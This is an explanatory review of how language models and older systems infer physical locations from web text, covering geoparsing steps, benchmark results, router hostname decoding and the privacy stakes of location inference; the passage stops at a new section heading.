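# Using large language models to infer physical locations from web text: accuracy, ambiguity and privacy risk

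## How text is turned into a place on the map

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate which physical place a text refers to. Sometimes they can also estimate where the writer lives, even if the writer never mentions a place. Geoparsing, a task older than language models, turns the place names in a text into coordinates. Gritta, Pilehvar and Collier (2018), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation*, list disaster response, disease monitoring and research on the Irish potato famine among its uses. Location inference uses indirect clues to work out a place that the text does not name. It affects privacy because people who keep their address out of their posts may still leave enough clues to narrow it down.

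An invented notice from the website of a county library service shows most of the difficulties:

> The State St library is closed until Monday. Please return books to the Springfield branch, next to the Lebanese bakery.

Local readers know at once which building has shut. A program has only the words, and perhaps the rest of the page.

### Named places, subjects and authors

It is easy to confuse the places a text names, the place it is about, and the location of its author or the server that hosts it. The notice names State St and Springfield, but it is about a single library building. Its author may work at the county's head office and the server may be in a data centre two states away, and the text mentions neither.

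*Geospatial Mapping and Navigation of the Web*, an early paper, separated the location of a user or server from the location that a page's content refers to. In *Application-Driven Web Resource Location Classification and Detection*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2005) gave each web page a provider location, a content location and a serving location, which is the area its readers come from. In their example, a site owner in Oklahoma publishes a page on tourism in Nevada for readers across the middle of the United States, so either state could be the correct answer, depending on whether the provider location or the content location is wanted.

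*A Survey of Location Prediction on Twitter* (Zheng, Han and Sun, 2017) distinguishes the places a post mentions, the place it was sent from, and its author's long-term home. Someone who lives in Toronto can post from Lisbon about a restaurant in Tokyo. A geoparser only has to map the word "Tokyo" correctly, which gives no hint that the author lives in Toronto. A high score on place names is therefore weak evidence that a system can find people's homes.

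### Recognition, resolution and the gazetteer

Geoparsing has two steps. Toponym recognition finds the place names, or toponyms, in a text, and toponym resolution decides which real place each one refers to. Gritta and colleagues illustrate the steps with a headline about a Springfield robber who escapes from Waldo County Jail, followed by a line about police in Maine. Recognition picks out "Springfield", "Waldo County Jail" and "Maine". Resolution then assigns coordinates to each. Springfield is placed at 45.39 degrees north and 68.13 degrees west, in a small Maine town, because the other two names rule out the better-known Springfields. The library notice has no such clues unless the county's name appears elsewhere on the page.

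Resolution normally relies on a gazetteer, a database that lists place names with their coordinates and the larger areas they belong to. Researchers often use GeoNames, which is free and covers the world. A geocoder is a service that uses this kind of data to turn a place name or an address into one or more coordinates. For "State St" alone it would return a long list, because streets of that name exist in many American cities, as *WebGeoInfer* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out. The geocoder doesn't receive the rest of the notice, so another part of the system has to choose among the candidates, which is the source of most of the difficulty in resolution.

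No gazetteer is complete. Plant collectors in New Zealand used a road junction called "Cabstand" as a landmark, but Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2026) did not find the name in the gazetteers they checked for *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records*.

### From rules to language models

Early systems looked up each place name and applied a rule of thumb, usually choosing the most populous place with that name. If a text didn't specify which Springfield it meant, this rule would choose the one in Missouri. Gritta and colleagues still recommend the rule as a baseline because it outperforms many more elaborate systems.

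Trained taggers, which came next, learn from sentences in which people have marked the place names. They learn which patterns of words tend to surround those names, but they still often rely on a word's most familiar meaning. In June 2018 Gritta and colleagues gave six popular taggers a sentence in which Milan was a person who spoke "Lebanese" with a Syrian. Five labelled Milan as a location and the sixth labelled it as an organisation.

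A large language model, by contrast, is trained on a vast body of general text, so it can use knowledge of the world and the whole passage to interpret the notice. It may connect the county's name in a page footer with one particular Springfield, and it can identify "Lebanese" as a description of the bakery's bread. In *Multilingual Synthetic Corpora for Geoparsing Using Large Language Models*, Ilyankou, Welscher and colleagues compared language models with older taggers on 317 short texts in German, Belarusian, Finnish and English. The best language model reached an F1 score of 0.84 across the four languages, against 0.48 for the best older tagger. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed names and false alarms.) Language models had written the test texts, which may have made them easier for other language models to read.

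The advantage shrinks when the older tagger gets suitable training. In *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2025) tested place-name recognition on 467 English documents about humanitarian crises. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a few examples in its instructions, scored an F1 of 0.84 when only exact matches counted. spaCy, a standard language-processing toolkit, scored 0.69 off the shelf and 0.84 after the team trained it on similar documents. In that comparison, using GPT-4o avoided the work of labelling thousands of names.

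Indirect clues are a different matter, and here too there were statistical methods first. In 2010 Cheng, Caverlee and Lee, in *You Are Where You Tweet*, estimated the home cities of American Twitter users from their words alone. From the posts of 130,689 users with known cities they worked out how the use of each word varied from city to city. They expected "howdy" to point to Texas, and "rockets" did peak near Houston, home of NASA and of a basketball team called the Rockets. The score of a city was a sum over all the words a user had written:

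score(city) = Σ p(city | word) × p(word)

Here p(city | word) is the chance that a user of the word lives in that city, and p(word) is how common the word is. With every word included, the method placed 10% of test users within 100 miles of home, because most words are used roughly in proportion to population. Keeping only the words whose use has a strong local peak, and smoothing the sparse counts for small cities, raised the figure to 51%.

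A language model does not need a special table of this kind because its training text already links slang, shops, teams and customs with places. For example, the "hook turn" is a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The model can also use the meaning of a sentence, which word counts do not capture.

Gazetteers still seem to be useful. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, tested text encoders, smaller language models that convert a passage into a list of numbers so that a computer can search for passages with similar meaning. Similar wording proved a poor guide to distance. One encoder's search for descriptions of Australia ranked Nelson, in New Zealand, above every major Australian city, with Austria next. Making the search follow a gazetteer's hierarchy, from country to province to city, improved broad placement but did little for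 fine detail. Encoders are much weaker than the chatbots of 2026, so the result applies most directly to systems that use encoders for a fast first search. Cafferata and colleagues used a full language model for resolution but still had it look up candidates in GeoNames.

### How much location data the web contains

Part of a model's geographical knowledge comes from web pages that state locations outright. In *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus*, Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimate that 18.7% of Common Crawl's documents contain a street address, a pair of coordinates or both. Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that publishes free copies of web pages, about 250 billion so far by the paper's count, and many of the datasets used to train language models derive from it.

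The team drew 39,900 random documents from each of three releases, dated 2019, 2021 and 2024, for a total of 119,700. A standard formula for survey samples required 38,416 per release for a margin of error of half a percentage point at 95% confidence. The team then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that can process very long documents, to extract examples of any addresses or coordinates from each document. The researchers reviewed by hand every reply longer than "None". They found addresses in 16.1% of documents, coordinates in 7.0%, and both in 4.3%.

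The researchers also checked 100 pages with reported locations and found every example on the page. In 100 pages where Gemini had found no locations, they found none either. But finding no misses in 100 pages is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, which would add about two percentage points to the total. The margin of half a point covers only chance variation in which pages were sampled.

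The 18.7% figure depends on what the team counted. They included placeholders such as "123 Main Street" and coordinates in the code of embedded maps. They left out landmarks mentioned without an address or a city, and descriptions such as a café at the foot of the Eiffel Tower. The library notice would probably not have counted, since "State St" without a number or a city does not identify a specific point. The figure is therefore too low as a measure of everything a model could learn about places. It also doesn't show how many pages expose somebody's home, because the count did not distinguish private addresses from those of shops.

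### Kinds of ambiguity

One name often belongs to many places. "Sydney" may be in Australia or Canada, and Cheng and colleagues found six American cities called Madison in a census gazetteer. A human reader can usually tell from context which place is meant, but short texts may contain no context.

One place can also go by many names. Old names survive in archives, spellings vary, and some languages change a name's ending depending on its role in the sentence. In Belarusian, "to London", "in London" and "from London" each require a different form of the city's name, so a program that searches for one fixed spelling will miss the others. Variant spellings can also lead a system to choose the wrong place. For "Dar-fur", the rule-based system that Cafferata and colleagues used as a baseline chose Dar es Salaam in Tanzania, and their language model chose North Darfur, which is only part of the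 region the text referred to.

Some words look like place names but mean something else. *Web-a-where* (2004), a paper on an early system for mapping web pages, gives "Berlin" as a surname and "Turkey" as a common noun. Names that keep a link with the place are harder to interpret. In "the US Embassy in Nairobi", "US" identifies the government that runs a building in Kenya, and in "Mexico changed the law", "Mexico" refers to a legislature. Gritta and colleagues call such uses associative, as opposed to literal uses, in which something is or happens at the place. Of the 2,720 toponyms they had labelled in 200 news articles, 47% were associative, so a map with a pin for every name would have almost half its pins in places mentioned only by association.

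Abbreviations require guesswork before a place can be looked up. "St" can mean Street or Saint, and a building's initials may mean nothing to people outside the organisation that uses it.

Vague regions have no agreed boundary or obvious central point. For "central Mediterranean", the rule-based baseline chose Davao, a city in the Philippines, possibly because GeoNames lists "central" among Davao's alternative names. The language model chose the Mediterranean Sea, which the annotators accepted. For "eastern South Sudan", the annotators wanted the whole country and marked the model wrong for choosing Eastern Equatoria, a state in the south-east. Many readers would consider that answer reasonable, so scores for vague regions depend partly on the convention the annotators use.

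### Measuring success

Scoring begins with a gold standard, the set of human-checked answers against which researchers compare a system's output. In recognition, precision is the share of the phrases a system marks that really are place names, and recall is the share of the real place names that it marks. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In resolution and location inference, a system may also give no answer, and coverage is the share of cases it does answer. Suppose a program receives ten library notices, gives a location for eight and gets six right. Its coverage is 80%. Its precision is six out of eight, or 75%, and its recall is six out of ten, or 60%. Recall here always equals precision multiplied by coverage. A system can raise its precision by giving no answer in hard cases, but this lowers its coverage.

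Researchers define "accuracy" differently. Zheng and colleagues divide the number of correct answers by the number of cases, while Yang and colleagues divide it by the number of locations extracted. The program with the ten notices would be 60% accurate by the first definition and 75% accurate by the second.

Whether an answer is correct also depends on the level of detail. If the library stands in Springfield, Massachusetts, the answer "Boston, Massachusetts" is right at country level but wrong at city level, and it can't be scored at street level because it names no street. Scoring by level treats places as labels, so at city level the next town over is as wrong as a city on another continent. Distance measures avoid this problem. One such measure is accuracy at 161 km (100 miles), the share of answers that fall within that distance of the true point. Cheng and colleagues scored their home-city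 estimates this way. Gritta and colleagues recommend the same limit for geoparsing because two gazetteers may put the centre of the same large region many kilometres apart, and a strict limit would mark a system wrong for using a different gazetteer from the one used for scoring.

A limit as generous as 161 km hides large errors. On the news articles that Gritta and colleagues labelled, the best system placed 95% of names within 161 km, yet no system had a mean error below 188 km, so the few misses must have been very far off. The limit also narrows the gap between weaker and stronger systems. Cafferata and colleagues compared their language model with the rule-based baseline on 969 toponyms. When only the exact gazetteer entry counted as correct, the model's precision was 88% and the baseline's was 69%. When any location within 161 km counted, the figures were 91% and 83%.

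Counting any answer within 161 km as correct may be tolerable for a news map. If a program places a flood in Philadelphia at New York, about 130 km away, the two dots nearly touch on a map of the world. But if the text is an anonymous post by someone who lives in Philadelphia, "New York" gets the same score as a spot 200 metres from the writer's front door, though only the second answer comes close to revealing where the writer lives. A circle with a radius of 161 km covers about 81,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Austria, while one with a radius of 1 km covers about three. Privacy depends on the size of the anonymity set, the group of people who still fit the answer, which can range from millions of people to a single household without changing the score.

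Studies that report accuracy at shorter distances are much more informative, because with a 161 km threshold, errors of 1 km and 100 km both count as correct. Fernando and colleagues compared a probability model with a language model at locating New Zealand place names from plant collectors' notes. The probability model placed 36% of the names within 1 km of their true location and the language model 31%, with median errors of 1.43 km and 1.80 km.

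## Benchmark tests on ambiguous place names

Most published scores for toponym resolution come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of texts with a known location for every place name. A system usually receives each name already marked in its surrounding text, so it only has to decide which place the name refers to.

### Listing and weighing candidates

A conventional system begins by looking the name up in a gazetteer and listing the entries that might match. This list has to be broad, because later steps can choose only from it. *Improving Toponym Resolution with Better Candidate Generation, Transformer-based Reranking, and Two-Stage Resolution* (Zhang and Bethard, 2023) describes a system called GeoNorm that looks for exact matches first. If it finds none, it accepts names that differ by up to two letters, then tries looser matches such as shared words or initials. "Austria" is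 only two letters away from "Australia", so a system that began with loose matching would list both for every mention of Austria. Starting with exact matches avoids this, and the misspelling "Australa" still leads to Australia.

The system then weighs two things: how often people write about each candidate, and how well each one fits the rest of the text. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(place | text) ∝ P(place) × P(clues | place)

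The prior, P(place), is the chance that the name means this place before anyone reads the surrounding text. The likelihood, P(clues | place), is the chance that a text about this place would contain the clues. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each place's product by the sum of all the products gives that place's probability.

Population often serves as the prior, since people write more about large places. Suppose a text mentions "Springfield" and a "state capitol", and the candidates are the cities in Missouri, Massachusetts and Illinois, of which only the last is a state capital. The invented likelihoods below assume that "state capitol" appears in half of all texts about the Illinois city and in 2% of texts about each of the others.

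| Springfield in | Population | Likelihood of the clue | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 169,000 | 0.02 | 3,380 | 5% |
| Massachusetts | 155,000 | 0.02 | 3,100 | 5% |
| Illinois | 114,000 | 0.5 | 57,000 | 90% |

Without the clue, Missouri would be the most likely answer, at 39%. The clue is 25 times as likely in a text about the Illinois city, which easily outweighs that city's one-third smaller population. Very small places need stronger evidence. The Springfield in Maine, the right answer for the headline about the jail, has about 300 inhabitants, so Missouri is favored by more than 500 to 1 until the text provides a clue as specific as "Waldo County".

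Zhang and Bethard give a similar example: the Minnesota State Patrol warns drivers in "Becker, Clay, and Douglas". Missouri has a more populous Clay County, but the patrol's name indicates that the warning refers to the one in Minnesota. To use such clues, GeoNorm first resolves the names of countries, states and counties, because they are less ambiguous, and then uses them as context for the remaining names.

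Some systems apply the prior to distances instead of probabilities. Gritta, Pilehvar and Collier (2018), in *Which Melbourne?*, built a neural network called CamCoder that reads up to 200 words on each side of a name and picks one of 7,823 tiles on a world map. It then measures how far each gazetteer candidate lies from that tile and shortens the distance for populous candidates:

adjusted distance = distance × (1 − 0.9 × population / population of the largest candidate)

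The method selects the candidate with the smallest adjusted distance. If the most populous candidate is 1,000 km from the predicted tile, it counts as 100 km away. A candidate at the same distance with half that population counts as 550 km away, and a hamlet gets almost no reduction. The team chose the factor of 0.9 because it gave the best results on their development data.

A large language model has no separate step for weighing a prior against the clues in a passage. Its training text mentions big cities more often than villages, which probably works much like a prior, and it picks up the clues as it processes the passage. Nobody can read the strength of either directly off the model, so testing whether it favors famous places too heavily requires texts about obscure ones.

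### Why some test sets are harder than others

The Local-Global Lexicon (LGL) contains 588 articles from 78 newspapers, mostly small American ones. Horde-Vo and colleagues report that 41% of its place names refer to small populated places. A Connecticut newspaper can print "Lebanon" to mean a nearby town without saying so, because its readers already know which Lebanon it means. Choosing the most populous match then gives the wrong place, and the article may contain little to correct the error.

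A program assembled the WikToR dataset from the opening paragraphs of 5,000 Wikipedia articles about places that share their names with others, such as the Santa Marias in California and the Philippines. Choosing the most populous place with the name gives the wrong answer for most of them. But an encyclopaedia article usually gives the province and country at the start, so a system that uses the text well has almost all the information required to identify the right place.

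GeoVirus has about 2,000 place names in 229 news reports about epidemics. Many are names of countries, which are rarely ambiguous. TR-News has 1,319 names in 118 articles from local and international outlets. GeoCorpora has 3,100 names in 6,648 tweets about events around the world in 2014 and 2015. Tweets give much less context than articles, but many of the places are well known.

These differences have a large effect on scores. In figures that Horde-Vo and colleagues compiled, CamCoder's accuracy at 161 km was 82% on GeoVirus, 76% on LGL, 67% on TR-News and 65% on WikToR. Its developers had checked their design on small parts of every set except TR-News, which may have lowered its TR-News score by a few points. Even so, a single system's scores varied by 17 points, so comparing scores from different test sets is a poor way to judge which of two systems is better.

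### A small model that writes out the full name

Language models can usually identify the state or province a town is in, but they are less reliable on its coordinates. *Toponym resolution leveraging lightweight and open-source large language models and geo-knowledge* (Hu, Kersten and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a model to identify the place and geocoders to find its coordinates. The model receives a passage with one marked place name and writes a longer version of the name that fits only one place. For "Paris" in a sentence about living in Texas, it should write "Paris, Texas, United States", which the geocoders then look up.

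The team had also tried training models to produce latitude and longitude directly. The coordinates were often wrong and varied between repeated answers for the same place. Other models have made similar errors. *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (Decoupes and Guille, April 2026) tested 29 open-weight models on the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous French municipalities. The best model had a mean error of 87 km. Some models left out the minus sign on western longitudes, which placed towns in Brittany east of the Greenwich meridian.

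Hu and colleagues fine-tuned five existing models, training them further on 4,291 examples of the task. The models had 7 or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), far fewer than current chatbots have. All but 145 of the examples came from LGL. ChatGPT wrote the rest, which were shorter and covered more of the world, and the researchers checked them by hand. Their fine-tuning method trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged, so the 7-billion-parameter models needed only about 14 GB of graphics memory.

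They tested the models on 83,365 names in seven sets. They excluded LGL because the models had been trained on it, and GeoVirus because they considered it too easy. The sets included three historical collections and GeoWebNews, the 200 news articles that Gritta and colleagues had labelled. The table gives accuracy at 161 km for a rule that always picks the most populous place, a vote among seven older systems, and the strongest of the small models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral.

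| Test set | Names | Most populous place | Vote of older systems | Fine-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-News | 1,319 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| GeoCorpora | 3,100 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| GeoWebNews | 2,601 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| English newspapers, 1780–1870 | 4,595 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| American Civil War records | 11,795 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Writing about the Lake District | 34,713 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
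| WikToR | 25,242 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Across all the names, Mistral scored 0.91, the vote scored 0.84, and the best single older system scored about 0.78. A fine-tuned model ten times the size of Mistral scored 0.93, a small gain for the extra computing.

Mistral did best on WikToR, where the population rule did worst. This fits the make-up of that set, in which priors such as population are misleading but the texts contain many clues. Hu and colleagues also grouped the names by population and found an accuracy of about 0.85 both for places with fewer than 5,000 people and for those with 5 to 10 million. The model therefore seems to have little bias towards large places, at least in texts like these.

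The overall figure mostly reflects two of the seven test sets, the Lake District texts and WikToR, which supply 72% of the names. The Lake District is only about 50 km across, so once a model has recognised the region, almost any answer inside it falls within 161 km of the right one. A score of 0.89 there is therefore weak evidence that the model can tell individual villages or hills apart. Mistral still scores higher than the vote when all seven sets have equal weight, averaging 0.90 against 0.85.

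Accuracy depended heavily on the geocoder. With Mistral's answers held fixed, accuracy was 0.60 when the team used only Nominatim, a geocoder based on OpenStreetMap, and 0.65 when they used only GeoNames. It rose to 0.89 with the commercial geocoder ArcGIS, and to 0.91 when they tried all three in turn until one gave a result. Nominatim and GeoNames need a nearly exact match, while ArcGIS tolerates some errors. When the model placed Dean Woods Road in Metcalfe County, Kentucky, instead of Adair County, Nominatim and GeoNames returned nothing, but ArcGIS found a location close to the road. This tolerance can also produce wrong matches. For "Zhejiang, China", a province with tens of millions of people, ArcGIS returned a village in another part of the country.

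Fine-tuning made less difference. Without it, Mistral scored 0.86 when given three worked examples in its prompt, slightly above the vote. Most of the necessary knowledge was evidently in the model before Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it.

When the models lacked that knowledge, they sometimes invented a place. Mistral put Kiri Kiri Prison, which is in Lagos, in Auckland, and it put Bellamy, a community in Alabama, in West Virginia. A tolerant geocoder may still return a point for a place that does not exist, so a user could see an ordinary map pin with no sign of the error. Roads, hospitals and rivers were harder to locate than towns for nearly every system. Only five methods placed at least 70% of roads and bridges within 161 km of their true location, even though that is a generous limit for a street.

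### Newer models scored without a geocoder

Welscher, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Ask an LLM?*, tested nine open-weight models without a geocoder, because a geocoder can correct a wrong answer if it is tolerant or fail to match a nearly right one if it is strict. They asked the models which country, which state or province, and which county or similar district each of 4,381 names from LGL belonged to, and compared the answers with a database of administrative boundaries.

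The best F1 scores were 0.99 for countries, 0.92 for states and 0.87 for counties. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored highest on countries and counties. The largest model in the test, an earlier Phi model with 42 billion parameters, scored lowest at all three levels, with 0.75, 0.66 and 0.58. Welscher and colleagues could not explain its low scores, but they are a reason not to choose a model by size alone.

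The county score is the most impressive because naming the right county is much harder than guessing a location to within 161 km, as many American counties are only a few dozen kilometres across. However, the team counted an answer as correct if its spelling was at least about 50% similar to the official name. They needed a loose rule to match "Clay County" with "Clay", but it may also have accepted some wrong answers, and they say they still have to test the threshold. None of the nine models was among the strongest of 2026, so stronger models would probably do better on the same names.

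Welscher and colleagues suggest that a geocoder may do better with a correct state than with a doubtful county. The Kentucky road example supports this idea, since the strict geocoders failed because the county was wrong. They have not yet tested the idea in an experiment.

### A test on humanitarian reports

Cafferata and colleagues tested both steps of geoparsing on texts that relief agencies use. They used 467 English documents with 8,213 marked toponyms for recognition, and 969 toponyms from 47 of those documents for resolution. They counted only literal uses of place names.

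In recognising place names, the trained version of spaCy tied with GPT-4o on exact matches, and both scored well above the untrained version. Much of the gap between the two spaCy versions came from deciding where a name begins and ends. The annotators treated "Rosario in Santa Fe province" as a single item, so marking "Rosario" and "Santa Fe province" separately was wrong under exact matching. When partial matches also counted, untrained spaCy reached an F1 of 0.93 and the trained version 0.94, compared with 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for GPT-4o. An organisation that only needs to know which places a report mentions may not need a large model for this step.

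The output format also affected the results. When GPT-4o returned a list, it found 86% of the place names in the text and 90% of its answers were right, counting partial matches. When it copied out the text and marked the names, it found 96%, but only 75% of its answers were right. Cafferata and colleagues argue that relief work should favour finding more names, because an expert can delete a wrong answer but may never notice that a village is missing.

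The resolution step used an agent, a language model that can call on other programs over several steps. The agent searched GeoNames, compared the entries with the document and either selected one or searched again. The baseline was a set of rules from *Leave no Place Behind* (2023), an earlier study by Belliardo, Kalimeri and Mejova. On exact entries, the agent had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.79, compared with 0.69 and 0.59 for the rules. Since recall equals precision multiplied by coverage (the share of names given an answer), the agent must have answered for about 90% of the names and the rules for about 86%. The agent's higher recall therefore came mostly from choosing more accurately, and only slightly from answering more often.

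The agent probably chose Eastern Equatoria for "eastern South Sudan" because it took "eastern" to mean a unit smaller than the country, and that state is an official region with a similar name. The rules gave the expected answer, South Sudan, without interpreting "eastern". A gazetteer of named units has no entry for the eastern part of a country, so any single entry would have been too broad or too narrow.

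"Dar-fur" caused an error at an earlier stage. The hyphen probably led the rules to match only "Dar", which would explain why they placed it in Dar es Salaam. The agent recognised the region despite the hyphen, so its choice of North Darfur is a much smaller error, though still serious for an agency deciding which districts need supplies.

Neither step's score includes the other step's errors. GPT-4o found 86% of the place names, and the agent placed 82% of the names it received within 161 km of the correct location. If these errors are independent, the whole process would place about 71% of the places in a document within that distance. GPT-5 found 99% of the names, though with more false alarms, and using it for the first step would raise the figure to about 81%.

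### Differences between regions

The newest models recognize place names about equally well in every region. GPT-5 missed 1% or 2% of names on every continent, while a small off-the-shelf version of spaCy missed 28% in Asia and 25% in Africa, but only 6% in Europe. Resolution accuracy is less even. The table gives the share of names that each system failed to place within 161 km, by the country's income group.

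| Country income | Rules | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Lower-middle | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Upper-middle | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| High | 0.65 | 0.07 |

The agent did better than the rules in every group. Cafferata and colleagues note that the gap between the best and worst groups also shrank, from 0.35 to 0.18, and they treat this as a gain in fairness. But the rules did worst in rich countries, while the agent did worst in poor ones, where relief agencies do much of their work. The agent's improvement over the rules was also smallest there, at five percentage points. The gap between continents did not shrink. The agent's error was 0.25 in Africa, 0.24 in Asia, 0.06 in the Americas and zero in Europe.

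The European figure should be treated with caution. Fewer than 2% of the literal place names in the documents were in Europe, so if the sample for resolution had a similar mix, the zero rests on fewer than 20 names. The same shortage has the opposite effect on recognition, making GPT-4o look worse on European places. More than half of the European places it marked were false alarms, against about a tenth of the African ones. A European country named in a report on a crisis in Africa may well refer to a donor government rather than a location, and with so few real European locations, even a moderate number of such mistakes makes up most of the European places marked.

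Gaps in the gazetteer may explain part of the problem in poorer countries, because the agent could select only places that GeoNames lists. When Belliardo and colleagues had matched 561 names from similar reports by hand, they found no suitable entry for 87 (16%). A shortage of training text about these places may also contribute. More text would help a model interpret a name, but it would not fill gaps in GeoNames. The published figures do not separate the two causes.

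Welscher and colleagues also found regional weak spots, but these are harder to interpret. On average, their models gave no country for 58% of the mentions of Iran and no district for 90% of the names in Gori, a municipality in Georgia. The team suspects that the models confused the country of Georgia with the American state. But a model that did so would presumably have named an American county, which would count as a wrong answer, and these figures count only blanks. A model asked which country Iran belongs to may also leave the answer blank because the name already answers the question. Each figure is based on only about 25 mentions.

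### What could make the scores too high

For the humanitarian study, the annotators corrected machine output instead of labeling every document from scratch. One compared an existing set of labels with GPT-4o's list and resolved the differences, and another did the same with spaCy's output. They would not have noticed a place that the old labels and both models missed. GPT-4o's list and the trained spaCy, which tied for the best exact-match score, are the systems most closely related to the output the annotators saw. This may have given them a small advantage over GPT-5. The advantage can't have been very large, because untrained spaCy supplied some of that output and still scored only 0.69 on exact matches.

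The resolution test has a similar weakness. Two annotators reviewed the answers from the agent and the rules before agreeing on the correct entry. People tend to accept a plausible suggestion when they see one, which would favour the system with more plausible answers. Independent labels for even a few dozen documents would show how large the effect is.

The test texts may also be in the models' training data. WikToR consists of Wikipedia articles, which language models almost always train on, and the answers for LGL, TR-News and WikToR have been freely available online for years. A model trained on an article about one particular Santa Cruz may recall the answer without using the clues in the text. Horde-Vo and colleagues studied a related question using text encoders that matched each name to a written description of a place. When they replaced descriptions built from a gazetteer with Wikipedia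 text, one encoder's country-level accuracy on GeoVirus rose from 26% to 53%, and they attribute such gains to memorised Wikipedia pages. But another encoder's accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, so memorisation can't fully explain the effect of changing the descriptions.

Mistral's lead on TR-News and GeoCorpora is harder to attribute to memorised encyclopaedia articles, but only texts written after a model's training can rule out memorisation. New test sets help until models are trained on them. *Towards Efficient and Accessible Geoparsing of UK Local Media*, a 2025 paper, introduces a hand-labelled collection of British local news with many small places and colloquial names. The collection also slightly broadens the geographic coverage of the benchmarks, which is badly needed. About 3,300 of LGL's names are in North America, and Ilyankou and colleagues note that most geoparsing collections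 are in English and about English-speaking countries. Good results on these collections are therefore poor evidence of how well a model would perform on a web page in Belarusian.

Finally, edited news is easier to interpret than most of the web. Reporters usually write in full sentences and name the town, and editors correct the spelling, while a shop's contact page or a forum post may contain only a fragment of an address. Some news tests also omit the most difficult names. When Gritta and colleagues measured resolution on GeoWebNews, they excluded the streets, buildings and festival venues that had no entry in GeoNames, about 8% of all the names. They would probably have excluded the "State St" in the library notice too.

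## Tests on abbreviations, relative descriptions and unlisted places

Unlike "State St", which looks like an address, some references to places match nothing in a gazetteer. Examples include an engineer's private code for a city, a spot described only by its distance from a bridge, and a farm that no database lists. A model then has to expand the code, calculate the spot's position, or infer the farm's location from other text about it.

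### City codes in server names

Network operators give many of their machines a hostname, a label attached to the machine's numerical internet address. Engineers often include the city, usually abbreviated, to help with repairs. *IP Geolocation through Reverse DNS* (Dan, Parikh and Davison, 2018) reports that in AT&T hostnames "pltn" stands for Pleasanton, California, and "chcgil" for Chicago, Illinois. The Chicago code is fairly easy to interpret because it ends in the state's abbreviation. The Pleasanton code is harder because removing the vowels from Palatine, a suburb of Chicago, leaves exactly the letters "pltn". Choosing Pleasanton takes some knowledge of how AT&T names its other machines.

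The simplest decoder searches each hostname for known city names and airport codes. When Dan and colleagues tried this on 1.15 billion different hostnames, they found a possible airport code in 23.5% and a possible city name in 14.1%. They treated both figures as upper limits because ordinary technical words also match. In a hostname, "mobile" usually refers to phones, not the city in Alabama, and "pool" to a pool of addresses, not the English village of Pool.

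Airport codes are especially troublesome because three letters easily turn up inside a longer word. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2017), in *HLOC*, point out that "lin", a code for Milan, also occurs in "Illinois", "Carolina" and "Dublin". Their first runs produced more than 20 possible places per hostname. They cut this to about four, mainly by leaving out places with fewer than 100,000 people and ignoring words such as "internet", and then tested the remaining candidates by timing. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a machine can't be more than 1,000 km away if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less. Among 961,000 routers that replied, the timings ruled out every candidate for 43%, confirmed one for 5% and were inconclusive for the rest.

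Later tools learned where each operator puts the location code. The best known, Hoiho, looks the code up in a list of airport codes, city names and other standard abbreviations, which fails when an operator invents its own. Thiagarajan, Carisimo and Bustamante (2025), in *The Aleph (ℵ)*, found that about two-thirds of the location codes they collected were invented, and counted 123 different labels for Tokyo. The Brazilian operator Claro uses "bva" for Boa Vista, in northern Brazil, but it is also the official code for Beauvais airport, near Paris, where Hoiho placed it.

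The Aleph uses GPT-4 Turbo to study each operator's hostnames separately. The model sorts a few hundred of them into groups with similar formats, writes a search pattern for each group, and proposes a city for every code that the patterns extract. Ordinary software then applies the patterns to the remaining hostnames, so covering 1.16 billion hostnames cost only about $500. The system found a location in 19% of them.

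Thiagarajan and colleagues checked some of these locations against operators' own information. The system correctly located 99.3% of about 211,000 Comcast addresses. The errors came from wrong labels, such as a San Francisco code on a machine in Denver, which better reading of the codes could not correct. The Japanese operator IIJ confirmed 30 of 31 locations; in the other case, the model read "mtk", which means Mitaka, as Matsukawa. All 38 codes that the team could compare with a list from Arelion, a Swedish operator, were correct, but the list had 95 codes, so coverage was only 40%. Precision was excellent in these checks, but they covered just three large operators.

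In the 2025 manuscript *Leveraging Language to Locate Routers*, Athar had models read hostnames directly instead of using the search patterns. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted 5,462 location codes from 35,000 hostnames, compared with 3,179 that Hoiho had extracted and accepted. Athar reviewed 2,265 of the additional codes by hand and judged 2,185 acceptable. One was "simms", which Gemini interpreted as the Simms Building in Albuquerque.

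No operator confirmed these locations, and the automatic comparison covered only the extracted letters, not the places Gemini attached to them. A model can extract the right letters and still attach the wrong place. For example, Gemini and OpenAI's o4-mini both recognised "cesa09" as one of Wisconsin's educational service regions but put it in the south of the state, when its office is in Tomahawk, in the north. The instructions may even have encouraged models to read locations into unrelated letters. One of their examples gives Gatwick Airport as the meaning of "gw" in a London hostname, although engineers normally use "gw" for "gateway".

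Language models have begun to enter commercial use for this task. IPinfo, a company that supplies locations for internet addresses, describes a 2025 internship project that connected an extended version of The Aleph to its production system. However, *Locating and Enumerating Anycast* (2026), a paper on services that share one address across many sites, still relies on Hoiho's fixed patterns and checks the answers by timing. Yang and colleagues found that older name taggers also fail on abbreviations in the web pages of internet-connected devices.

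### From an anchor to a box

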